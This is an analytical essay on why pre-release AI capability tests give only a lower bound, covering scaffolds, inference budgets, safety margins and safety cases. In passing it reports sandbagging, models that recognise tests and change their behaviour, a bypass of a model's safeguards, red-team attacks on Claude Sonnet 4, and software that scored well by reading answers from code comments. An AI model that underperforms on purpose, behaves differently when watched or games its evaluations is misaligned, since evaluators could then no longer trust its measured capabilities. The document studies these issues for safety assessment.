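# Can assessment before release cope with AI capabilities discovered afterwards?

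## What is assessed before release, and what can change afterwards

Pre-deployment assessment is the testing and risk analysis that developers complete before releasing large general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The tests look for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what precautions. Much regulation also concentrates on this stage, as Goemans, Altman and colleagues observe in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. But people can learn to do more with a model after its release, even if its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, stay the same.

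Suppose a developer tests a new model on a simulated attack against a company's network. The developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards if a model completes the attack in at least half of its attempts. The model succeeds once in ten tries, so the developer releases it with ordinary safeguards. Five months later, an outside programmer publishes a scaffold, which is software that lets the model keep notes, run several attempts side by side and compare the results. With the scaffold, the model succeeds six times in ten without any retraining. The original result was accurate for the test conditions, but the released model now meets the policy's threshold for stronger safeguards.

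That sequence is hypothetical, but its central step occurred on a harmless test in July 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Its official software discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol after every move, and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and summarised the old history instead, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output. Puzzle games don't measure danger, and both settings were already standard in OpenAI's products, so the result is evidence only of how much a score can depend on the software around a model.

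### The parts of an assessment

An assessment starts from a threat model, which describes who might use the AI system to cause harm, what harm they might cause, and the steps they would take. Developers usually write it with specialists. In biology, for example, the specialists may judge that novices fail mainly because they lack laboratory skill, so the developers would test how much the system helps with laboratory work.

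Capability tests come next. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of current practice by an industry body of leading developers, describes three kinds. A relative assessment compares the new model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model the developer considers safe, and takes days. A bottleneck assessment checks the model for the skill that specialists think attackers lack, and may take a couple of weeks if the model is close to a dangerous level of capability. In a threat simulation, novices might attempt a safe version of much of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and the testers measure the difference in results. Threat simulations give the most direct evidence of the three, but they take too many resources for developers to run them on every model.

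The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which its policy or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Safeguards include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, and restricting who may use it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" in cyber capability in April 2026, and therefore added safeguards and opened a Trusted Access programme. The paper also reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished six attempts in ten on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack in 32 steps, compared with two in ten for GPT-5.5. But Anthropic's scaling policy had no cyber threshold, so the result triggered nothing under that policy, though Anthropic could still act for other reasons.

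The release decision comes last, and the Forum recommends giving it to someone other than the testers, with the authority to refuse. A developer can still have concerns about a model that passes. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) states that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the company's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. But the model's cyber results had risen enough that Google began testing more often and brought forward its work on safeguards.

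The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the results of a pre-release assessment may not last. Outside techniques improve quickly after a launch, so abilities that nobody could draw out on release day may be accessible months later. The Forum suggests leaving a safety margin below the threshold or giving the result an expiry date.

### Capability, and the ways to bring it out

Capability here means what a model can do under some achievable conditions, even if no one has made it do so yet. In this sense, GPT-5.6 Sol was already capable of solving all six levels of one ARC-AGI-3 game when the official leaderboard showed no leading model getting past the first.

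Elicitation is the effort to find the conditions under which a model performs a task best. Rewording a prompt and trying again is the simplest example. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes putting as much effort into elicitation as a motivated bad actor would, but concedes that this leaves no clear stopping point, because there will always be another way to raise the score.

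Post-training enhancements are techniques that improve a trained model without repeating the main training run. One is to add a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of work. ARC Prize runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, and its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with a scaffold that let the model carry forward notes of its choosing, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its hidden reasoning. Another is to raise the inference budget, which is the amount of computation a model may use on one task, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for the British government, and its *More compute, more capability* reports that no model it tested could finish The Last Ones, a task that takes a human expert about 20 hours, on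 fewer than 30 million tokens.

Unlike both, fine-tuning changes the model's weights, by training it further on a smaller set of data. Before releasing its gpt-oss model in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make it, and published the results as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

A developer's options after a late discovery depend on who holds the weights. Users reach a hosted model through its provider's servers, so the provider can change or withdraw access. Anthropic's Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is an example. Three days later, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the US government issued an export control directive after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that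 the model returned to users worldwide on 1 July.

Nobody could have done the same with an open-weight model, such as gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can copy, alter and share the weights without the developer seeing. For these models, the assessment before release is the last one the developer can act on by limiting access. But hosting a model instead of releasing its weights may only postpone the problem. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites cyber tests by AISI in which the leading open-weight models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier.

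### Four events that look alike

At least four kinds of surprise after release are commonly called "new capabilities", and they need different remedies.

Testers sometimes miss a capability that a model already has at release, even though their existing methods could have revealed it. One cause is that tests limit how much computation the model can use. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, note that many evaluations give a model one chance to submit an answer and a modest number of tokens, so a failure may only mean that the model ran out of tokens. Better testing before release is an incomplete remedy, because it is far easier to show that a model has a capability than to show that it lacks one.

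In other cases the capability is present, but the technique that brings it out is not invented until later. Goemans and colleagues cite a method called recursive self-aggregation, in which a model drafts many solutions and merges them over several rounds. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight model, matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini set to high reasoning effort. A tester who applied every method known at release could still fail to detect such a gain. The developer can leave a margin for it, try to forecast it, or test again when the technique appears. In practice, these cases are hard to distinguish from missed capabilities, because one laboratory may know of a technique months before another.

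Fine-tuning or special data can also add a capability that the released model lacked. Goemans and colleagues use the term "asset gain" for improvements that come from things the testers never had, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised hardware. A fine-tuned copy has different weights, so a test of the original does not strictly describe it. But some fine-tuning adds very little. If it only stops a model from refusing requests, it exposes an ability the model already had, which is why developers often test a version that seldom refuses. In cases between these two, it may be impossible to say how much of a fine-tuned model's skill was latent in the original.

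Finally, a model's capability may stay the same while the world around it changes. In a bottleneck assessment, evaluators might conclude that a model is safe because novices lack some other skill that an attack requires. If a second model or a commercial service later supplies that skill, the first model becomes more dangerous even though its score hasn't changed. As tokens get cheaper, a small group may also be able to afford an attack that once only a state could. Goemans and colleagues add what they call diffusion effects, where the hazard comes from scale, as when one model becomes so dominant that its subtle flaws appear everywhere at once. Rerunning the old capability tests would reveal none of these changes, so someone has to revisit the threat model.

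These events often happen together. For example, a system for finding software flaws may combine a new scaffold with a large budget, and become cheap enough to matter only a year later. One reasonable objection is that the base model still sets the limits, since the most impressive scaffolds run on models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing the model remains necessary, but argue that cheap improvements let more people reach a dangerous level of capability, even if the maximum does not rise. That seems right, and it also means that even a correct result from release day becomes less informative over time.

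### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Capability is separate from propensity, which is what a model tends to do. A model may be able to deceive people skilfully but rarely do so. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) bases its testing scheme on this distinction, with one set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities and another for the propensity to apply them harmfully. Capability and the strength of the safeguards matter most when a person misuses a model, because the person supplies the intention. For a model to cause harm without being asked, it needs both the capability and the propensity.

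Capabilities and propensities also call for different measurements. One success can establish a capability, whereas a propensity is a rate that depends on which situations the testers sample. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking*, the safety documentation for that model, describes one approach, in which the company took users' anonymised conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write its own final reply to each, and labelled the replies automatically. Even a low rate can matter at scale. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 conversations, a million conversations will produce about ten cases, and a test of a thousand will most likely produce none.

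A model's propensities can also shift after release. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety differed by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) illustrates why with a medical example. A model with no scaffold answers a question about a drug interaction immediately, while the same model inside a scaffold that requires a patient history asks about allergies and other medicines first.

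Propensity can also hide a capability, because a model that tends to hold back in tests will look less capable than it is. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the announcement of an international scientific review, warns that some models can now distinguish tests from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

Shevlane and colleagues concluded in 2023 that evaluation would often have to continue after release, partly because developers update their models and users find new applications and prompts. Their ideal was a continuous review in which the developer could restrict or end a deployment at any time, which works for a hosted model.

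### Environmental impact assessment as a comparison

Environmental regulators have worked with a similar problem for much longer. Environmental impact assessment (EIA) predicts a project's environmental effects before a public body approves it. It began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, and governments around the world have since adopted versions of it. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual sequence. A team consults the people with a stake in the project and sets the area and period to study. It predicts the possible impacts, including those that could combine with the effects of other projects. It then proposes ways to avoid, reduce or compensate for them, estimates what impacts will remain, and judges whether those are significant. The findings go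 into an environmental impact statement (EIS), and officials weigh them against the project's benefits.

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) resembles the assessment of AI before release in its timing. A mine or a dam is hard to undo, so approval has to rest on a prediction, and some effects arrive late. Acid, for example, can keep draining from a mine after it closes. EIA also has a long record, including audits that compare predictions with outcomes and court rulings on when an agency must reopen an impact statement. The comparison is weakest where users can add to what a model does after it has been assessed, since a mine's neighbours have no similar way to enlarge the mine. Prediction is therefore probably harder for AI than the environmental record suggests.

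## Why a test before release sets only a lower limit

Users can add to a released model, so its score from before release is only a lower limit on what it can do, and it may do much better. Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, describe a provider's own evaluation as a "lower bound, not an upper bound". But a decision to release a model as safe depends on an upper limit. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) concludes that developers have to protect against more than the tests demonstrated, without knowing how much more.

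The argument has three premises, all of which need some qualification. Success in a test proves that a capability exists, failure proves only that the methods tried did not produce it, and more methods are available after release, with their number still growing.

### Success, failure and time

A successful result is evidence of a capability only if the test was sound. Riegler and colleagues used a swarm of small models to attack Claude Sonnet 4 with 225 prompts, and an AI judge scored 40% of the attacks as successful. One of the researchers read the responses to the attacks scored as successful and found no usable harmful content. The judge had often given credit for neatly structured refusals. In a separate experiment, an early version of the team's bug-finding software scored 100% because it was reading the answers from comments in the code.

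Once testers have excluded errors like these, a single success is strong evidence that the model has the capability. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a test procedure gives a false positive 1% of the time, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 100.

Failed attempts to elicit harmful responses are harder to interpret, because testers might use them to answer either of two questions. One is how often the model responds harmfully to prompts like those in the test. If testers try 520 prompts and get no harmful responses, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.57%. (Dividing three by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.) This is useful for common harms, because a model that responds harmfully to 1% of such prompts would pass the test only about once in 200 tries. But a model that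 does so once in 1,000 prompts would pass 59% of the time. The limit also applies only to the kind of prompt tested. If the harm is concentrated in requests that users send constantly but the test almost never includes, a clean result puts no limit on harm in real use.

The other question is whether any method could bring out a capability. More prompts of the same kind hardly help, because a capable model and an incapable one would probably both fail to show it. To learn from a failure, testers need to know how often the same effort succeeds on a model that has the capability. Kaur imagines a campaign by a red team, a group that plays the attacker, which succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of nine. For a harm that appears once in 1,000 prompts, an ordinary benchmark would need about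 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. If the campaign succeeded against 90% of both groups, its failure would provide no evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

Testers can estimate how often they would elicit a dangerous capability by testing a positive control, a model they already know has it. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report the rate. This is largely why a failure to elicit the capability is only weak evidence that a model lacks it.

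The premise about time is most secure for open-weight models. A small group tests the model to a deadline before release, while users have no deadline afterwards and can all use a scaffold that one of them publishes. The provider of a hosted model can block some methods, for example by capping the inference budget or closing accounts.

### What an inability argument has to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, use the term "inability argument" for the claim that a system is safe because it could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if someone removed all its restrictions. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers then relied mainly on inability arguments, typically supported with capability evaluations.

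Clymer and colleagues divide the argument into premises. A red team must list the strategies by which users, or the system itself, could cause the harm. It must then design proxy tasks, safe stand-ins that the system would have to manage before it could carry out those strategies. The system must fail these tasks even after fine-tuning on them, and fine-tuning must be a reliable way to bring out such skills. The system must also keep failing as it learns, or as people modify it, throughout the period the safety case covers. Finally, the red team must be "sufficiently competitive" with the people it stands in for.

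Late discoveries threaten this argument because no red team will find the best scaffold for every task. The developer therefore has to argue that scaffolds will not improve enough to matter, or watch for improvements and test again. Watching is useful only if the weights are secure, because the developer must be able to withdraw a system that becomes dangerous.

The premise about fine-tuning is also open to doubt. Testers usually train the model on human demonstrations, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that models may do better with methods no human would use. On one set of AI research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. A model trained to copy humans could therefore look weaker than it is.

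In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) work through an inability argument for cyberattacks. They consider whether a model could raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice in finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string, and the pass marks correspond to the skill of different attackers. The developer must also show that the testers did not miss capabilities because they made too little effort or because the model was sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

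All this covers only known forms of attack. For new ones, even this template for arguing inability relies on monitoring after release, a written procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.

### The argument as a formula

Give a score to every combination of enhancements and inference budget. Let *L* be the best score over the combinations the testers tried, and *U(t)* the best score over those available to users at time *t*. If users can do everything the testers did, then

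*L* ≤ *U(t)*.

The condition sometimes fails. Testers may have access that users lack, such as a version of the model that never refuses or permission to fine-tune a hosted model. If that advantage is large enough, *L* can exceed *U(0)*, and the test then gives an upper limit for release day. The advantage shrinks as users' methods improve, and it is much smaller for an open-weight model, which users can fine-tune themselves.

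Now let *M* be the safety margin, the capability threshold minus *L*. The margin is adequate until the next assessment only if

*U(t)* − *L* < *M*

at every moment until then.

In an invented example, a model scores 40 in its tests and the threshold is 60. Users start with the same methods as the testers, and their best score rises by four points a month. It reaches 60 after five months, so the developer has to reassess the model by then. If the testers had missed eight points, so that users could already score 48 on release day, the limit would be three months. If reassessment and new safeguards together take a month, the work has to start a month earlier.

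Testing again does not restore the margin. If the developer retests after four months and correctly measures 56, only four points are left, and at the same pace the model will reach the threshold a month later. Repeated testing gives warning, but if the gains continue, the developer will eventually need the stronger safeguards.

A sudden jump breaks the schedule. Suppose that two months after release someone publishes a scaffold that adds 15 points at once:

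| Months after release | Best available score with steady gains | Best available score with a jump in month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 44 | 44 |
| 2 | 48 | 63 |
| 3 | 52 | 67 |
| 4 | 56 | 71 |
| 5 | 60 | 75 |

The model passes the threshold three months before the planned reassessment, even though the forecast of four points a month was otherwise right. A safe margin would have to cover both the steady gains between assessments and the largest plausible jump. If the developer sets aside 15 of the 20 points for a jump, the other five cover only about five weeks of steady gains. Testing again as soon as a new technique appears would only shorten the time the model spends above the threshold.

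The formula also treats all points as equal, but going from 56 to 60 may be much harder or easier than going from 40 to 44. A score of zero on a difficult task also gives little idea of how far the model is from succeeding. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing the components of a dangerous task and easier versions of it. The margin is then the difference in difficulty between the tasks the model can do and the dangerous one.

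### Gains from outside the model

*U(t)* rises through what Goemans, Altman and colleagues call "non-model gains", which are improvements that come from neither the main training run nor the standard training that follows it.

Inference gain comes from using more computation when the model runs. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, has made models better at using this extra computation. In one cited comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, a generally stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This matters for safety because a developer can put safeguards around a hosted model, but an attacker with a large budget may get similar results from an open-weight model.

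Systems gain comes from tools, prompts, scaffolds and narrow fine-tuning. Most products built on a model do not extend what the best systems can do, and basic tools add less as models improve. Complex setups, such as teams of agents with many tools, can add more when the model is better. A scaffold that added little to last year's model may therefore add a lot to this year's, so testers cannot assume that old estimates still hold.

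Asset gain could be large, but only the few who hold the restricted data or hardware can benefit, and outsiders have almost no way to estimate its size.

The authors expect three further sources to become more important. Embodiment means putting a model in control of a robot or other physical device, where a factual error or a successful attempt to bypass its safeguards could injure someone. Continual learning means that a model's weights change as people use it. A safe model could then become unsafe if a malicious user fed it bad data or if it accidentally lost some of its safety training. Most current models have fixed weights because learning new tasks this way tends to damage old skills. Diffusion effects arise from interactions between AI systems as well as from scale. For instance, trading agents could set off a chain of failures in financial markets that no test of a single agent would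 reveal.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues describe three ways in which governance based on the model can then break down. "Elicitation failure" means the developer cannot find out what the model can do, which in the formula is a large gap between *U(t)* and *L*. "Mitigation failure" means the developer finds a dangerous capability but cannot contain it, so even a perfect test would not be enough. "Overhang cost" is the expected harm from a capability the developer failed to find. As it rises, a margin that was once reasonable becomes too small, even if the gap in scores stays the same. The paper concentrates on elicitation failure.

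Inference gains are the most promising of these gains to forecast, because researchers have begun to find regular relationships between computation and performance. Systems gains are harder to extrapolate, though experiments can measure what particular enhancements add. Even the present size of asset gains and diffusion effects is difficult to estimate.

The steady four points a month in the example therefore describes inference gains at best, and other kinds of gains seem more likely to arrive as jumps. The paper also concedes that basing safety decisions on forecasts is currently difficult. For now, the formula is more useful for showing what a developer has assumed than for calculating a date.

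### Does the base model still set the ceiling?

The main objection remains that the base model limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve. If that limit is fixed and good testers already get close to it, *U(t)* soon levels off and a test before release is nearly sufficient.

A poor scaffold can hide much of a model's capability. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison in which a single model's pass rate ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the scaffold. But competent testers can apparently keep up with the commercial products of their day. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's fairly simple scaffolds with the specialised coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, and the products did no better with either Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Neither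 result covers scaffolds that nobody has invented yet.

The objection also has some theoretical support. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a "base model barrier" for training that rewards only correct final answers. In the worst case, any such method may need exponentially many checks of its answers to improve significantly on the base model. But the worst case may be far from typical, and some experiments suggest that training can extend what a model can solve. *KARL* (2026) reports that a trained agent solved problems in two attempts that its base model could not solve in 16. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a model trained with a special curriculum solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times. In the same study, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning solved slightly fewer problems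 on average within 256 attempts than the base model did.

Whether these results show a higher ceiling depends on how the ceiling is defined. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) calls it the capability boundary and defines it as the set of problems a model would solve at least once given unlimited attempts, with a fixed number of steps in each. Training expands this boundary only if the trained model solves a problem that the base model never could. Solving the same problems more reliably counts as a gain in efficiency. By this definition, even 256 failed attempts do not prove that the base model lacked the ability. Tests of base models therefore also set only a lower limit, so nobody can measure the ceiling directly.

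With unlimited attempts, the definition would also put almost any problem with a written answer inside the boundary, because a language model usually gives every possible answer at least a tiny probability. The practical question is how much money, skill and time a success requires.

This supports the reply by Goemans, Altman and colleagues that cheap improvements widen access even under a fixed ceiling. In the formula, each group of users has its own *U(t)*. A government with a large budget may be close to the ceiling on release day, while novices' best available score keeps rising for years. The base-model objection is therefore fairly persuasive for the most capable attackers, but much less so for everyone else.

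Another experiment by Riegler and colleagues is a good reason to test whole systems, but it does not refute the objection, because it does not show that a scaffold can draw great ability out of a weak model. They built a bug-finding system around a very small model (1.2 billion parameters), and it found all nine flaws they had planted in a short program. Without the hand-built components, the same model could not trigger any of them. But pattern matching and inputs prepared by hand accounted for seven of the nine, and the one find credited to the model duplicated another component's work. The team had also refined the system on the same nine flaws. Since conventional software did nearly all the work, withholding the model would hardly have hindered an attacker.

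### When a failed test can support a claim of safety

Sometimes a model's score stops rising however hard the testers try. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues advise testers to continue until further effort brings diminishing returns and, ideally, no known approach would predictably produce a large improvement. It isn't always clear when testers have reached that point. McFadyen and colleagues counted a score as nearly flat if it was rising by less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens (about 0.3 points over the final doubling) at the largest budget tested. By this measure, all ten models they tested on a set of hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens, and so were three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million.

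On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, all six models' scores levelled off within 16,000 tokens, but letting the models submit several answers still raised them. A score that has stopped rising with more tokens can therefore still improve with another change. Limits on the number of turns, timeouts and poor handling of long histories can also create a false plateau. A plateau in one model also may not carry over to the next. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. A plateau can show at most that *L* is close to *U(0)* for the methods known at release.

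A claim of safety has a firmer basis when the threat model covers only attackers with limited resources. Redwood Research proposes testing with a stand-in at least as capable as the feared attacker. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors probably has more people and more skill than all the lone terrorists it represents. Terrorists can also use what the machine learning research community publishes, and no developer could assemble a stand-in for that entire community. But the red team can use the same publications and stay ahead if it repeats its tests as methods improve. The developer could also check the red team's skill with a positive control. This reasoning holds only while the weights are secure, and only for the attackers in the threat model. A state, for example, may be more capable than a red team chosen to represent lone terrorists.

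A wide margin can be convincing when a model is very weak. Clymer and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, though they find it difficult to completely rule out a dangerous improvement even there. For models closer to the threshold, the developer has to decide how much margin is enough. A contributor to the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?* argued that strict guarantees against future methods are not achievable but probabilistic forecasts may be. A developer could predict a range of future scores and treat the model differently if the upper end of the 95% range crosses the threshold. In the invented example, the forecast for month three might be 52 with an upper end of 61, so the developer would have to act before month five. The reliability of such a range depends on the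 record of past jumps used to produce it.

The margin has to last until the next assessment for a hosted model, but as long as anyone might misuse a copy for an open-weight one. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues therefore say that a safety case for an open-weight model may need more foresight.

Margins also shrink as models improve. Clymer and colleagues expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive tasks would have at least some dangerous capabilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would eventually be unable to argue that their models lack dangerous capabilities, and would have to show instead that nobody will use those capabilities to cause unacceptable harm. This has already happened in cybersecurity with GPT-5.5, whose "High" classification required OpenAI to base its case for release on safeguards.

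## Experiments on prompting, scaffolds and computing budgets

To set a safety margin, a developer needs some idea of how far a model's score could rise after release. Researchers can measure part of that rise by keeping the weights fixed and changing only the prompt, the scaffold or the inference budget. In their experiments, a larger budget can raise scores a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. The results for scaffolds conflict, partly because many comparisons had weak controls.

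### Early estimates

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare enhancements whose inventors had tested them on different benchmarks. Five extra points on a mathematics test and five on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress, so they converted each gain into training computation. Suppose a model trained with computation *C* scores *p*, and the same model with an enhancement scores *p\**. If a model without the enhancement would need training computation *C′* to reach *p\**, then

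compute-equivalent gain = *C′* / *C*.

Chain-of-thought prompting, for instance, gives the model worked examples so that it reasons step by step. On school mathematics problems, it improved the 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. Google had trained both versions on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about nine times as much computation, and the compute-equivalent gain is roughly nine.

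Most of the enhancements in the survey improved performance as much as using more than five times the training computation would have, and some as much as using more than 20 times. Where an enhancement needed fine-tuning, this typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. But much of the survey covers enhancements that change the model's weights through fine-tuning, unlike the ones in this section. Prompts and scaffolds need no extra training, though they often use more computation per answer. GPT-3.5 in a scaffold called LATS, which searches through many possible solutions, beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a programming benchmark, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a direct answer would have.

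The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and the researchers whose results they used had an incentive to choose benchmarks that made their methods look good. When Davidson and colleagues recalculated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting with newer models, it was smaller. A high ratio can also just mean that extra training barely helps on that benchmark. For many agent tasks the ratio is meaningless, because no model can do the task without a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues also expected diminishing returns from combining enhancements, so multiplying the separate ratios would probably exaggerate the total.

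In March 2024, METR published an experiment in which agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 attempted 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a simple web service and answering difficult science questions. In a basic scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time, and the version OpenAI released in June 2023, after further training, 30%. METR then kept that version's weights fixed and added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, an increase small enough to be due to chance. Two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's basic one.

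METR considered this tentative evidence that large gains are hard to find once a developer has competently trained a model to act as an agent. But METR had tried only some of the known techniques and expected that considerable improvement was still possible. Its agents' scores had stopped rising by 500,000 tokens, which looks very small compared with the budgets in more recent work.

### A larger experiment on inference budgets

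The most extensive of these experiments is by McFadyen and colleagues, a team based mainly at AISI. It covers 12 models and seven benchmarks. The five main benchmarks are TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields), FrontierMath and the harder part of HealthBench. The team ran six of the models on all five, namely Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4.

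The remaining two benchmarks are about hacking, and their data came from earlier AISI tests under almost the same conditions. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag exercises, and five had attempted The Last Ones.

In the main experiment, every model worked in the same plain scaffold, a loop in which it reasons, acts and looks at the result. McFadyen and colleagues made three changes to the usual test conditions:

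- They allowed 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. They describe these budgets as ten to a thousand times the usual defaults.
- When the history of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older parts with its own summary, so it could continue for longer than its memory would otherwise allow.
- A model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. If it submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row, the attempt ended.

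Each model attempted every task five times in each of two conditions. In the feedback condition, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct, and the attempt ended once it answered correctly. On HealthBench, the feedback was a partial score. In the no-feedback condition, the model received the same acknowledgement whether its answer was right or wrong.

The scoring method shows how performance depends on the budget. For attempt *i*, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if any submission was correct and 0 if none was, and let *κ*ᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first submitted a correct answer. The score of the attempt at a budget of *t* tokens is

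*S*ᵢ(*t*) = *s*ᵢ if *κ*ᵢ ≤ *t*, and 0 otherwise.

The average of *S*ᵢ(*t*) over all attempts gives a curve. Suppose that, of five attempts, one succeeds after 2 million tokens, another after 8 million, and the other three fail. The curve stays at zero until 2 million tokens, where it rises to 20%, then rises to 40% at 8 million. A single set of long attempts therefore also gives an estimate for every smaller budget. The curve never falls, because a wrong answer later in an attempt does not cancel an earlier correct one.

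### How much the larger budgets added

The table shows the gain in score from raising the budget from the top of each benchmark's usual range to the largest in the experiment. Gains are averages across models, in percentage points except for HealthBench, which has its own point scale. The figure after ± is the spread. The last column divides each gain by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

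| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

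On FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, the spread in gains is nearly as large as the average gain of about 12 points, so the average is a poor guide to any particular model. The FrontierMath result also comes from only 12 problems. A model that goes from always failing one of them to always solving it gains about eight points. The problems are public, so newer models' training data may include some of them.

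The small gain on TerminalBench in the table is not evidence that scores had levelled off. Some evaluators already allow about 7.3 million tokens there, so the experiment raised the budget by little more than a third. The rate of improvement for each tenfold increase in budget is close to that on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the limit of 10 million tokens. It would be risky, however, to extend that rate far beyond the limit.

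SWE-Bench Pro scores hardly moved when the budget nearly doubled, and HealthBench scores stayed almost flat over a 600-fold increase. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that more tokens help when a task lets the model use them productively, for example to search for another approach, run code or check its work. The models had no tools for the HealthBench questions, and thinking longer would not supply knowledge they lacked. The flat scores could also be due to the scaffold or to the AI judge that graded the answers.

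No single safety margin for extra computation would therefore suit every capability. A developer would have to measure how performance changes with computation for each kind of dangerous task, over a range that includes what an attacker could afford.

### Why newer models gain more

The hacking exercises are the closest of these benchmarks to a capability that developers worry about. All ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, a hundred times the budget at which METR's agents had levelled off in 2024, so their scores partly reflect where AISI chose to stop. Cost would not necessarily make an attacker stop there, since McFadyen and colleagues list a cost cap of $60 for earlier AISI tests with up to 50 million tokens.

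A higher score on these exercises makes a successful attack on a real company more plausible, but it does not measure how likely such an attack is or how much damage it would do. Each exercise isolates a particular skill, such as attacking a website or breaking a code, and The Last Ones is one simulated network.

To find out why newer models did better with large budgets, McFadyen and colleagues separated three kinds of improvement. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate attempts, which excludes most lucky successes. Reliability is how often the model solves the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is the number of tokens it needs to solve them.

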